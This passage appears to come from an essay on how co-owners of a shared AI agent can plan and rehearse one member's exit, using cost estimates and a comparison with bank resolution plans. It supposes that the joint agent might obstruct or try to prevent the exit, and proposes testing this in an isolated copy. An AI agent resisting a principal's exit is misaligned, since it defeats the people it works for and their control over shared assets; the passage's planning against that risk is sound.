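Rehearsals can be worth their expense. Suppose a yearly rehearsal raises the chance that Chloe's exit works from 80 to 95 percent, which reduces her average loss from leaving from 8.8 to 6.7 units. If she has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, that reduction is worth about 0.1 units a year. In the early removal test, the group earned 15 units a year together and 13 with Chloe apart, so suspending her agent for a week would lose the group about 0.04 units. That leaves about 0.06 units a year to cover her helpers and the custodians.

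Large US banks submit plans every two years, which is not often enough for AI agents because stored copies quickly fall behind newer ones. A full rehearsal every year seems more reasonable, with a shorter one whenever the members change their bank, a custodian or the base model.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank resolution begins when a bank is failing, and its main purpose is to protect everybody else. Chloe may want to leave a joint agent that is doing well because it no longer suits her. The banks' experience is therefore a better guide to separating a complicated organisation under pressure than to leaving at will.

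Regulators also have powers that Chloe lacks. They can replace a bank's managers and transfer its assets without anyone's consent. To speed up the takeover of Credit Suisse, the Swiss government suspended the right of shareholders at both banks to vote on it, and the central bank offered up to 250 billion francs in loans. Chloe has only her contracts, her keys and whatever a court will eventually order. She also can't replace the joint agent's management and keep the rest, because the agent that may be obstructing her also holds the information about where everything is.

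Ana, Ben and Chloe can copy the joint agent into an isolated system with invented accounts and rehearse the entire exit, including an attempt by the agent to prevent it. A bank can't rehearse its whole failure, because clients who saw it enter a practice bankruptcy might withdraw real money. But the isolated copy can't show how real banks and custodians would respond, so Chloe still has to test their responses with small orders and practice requests.
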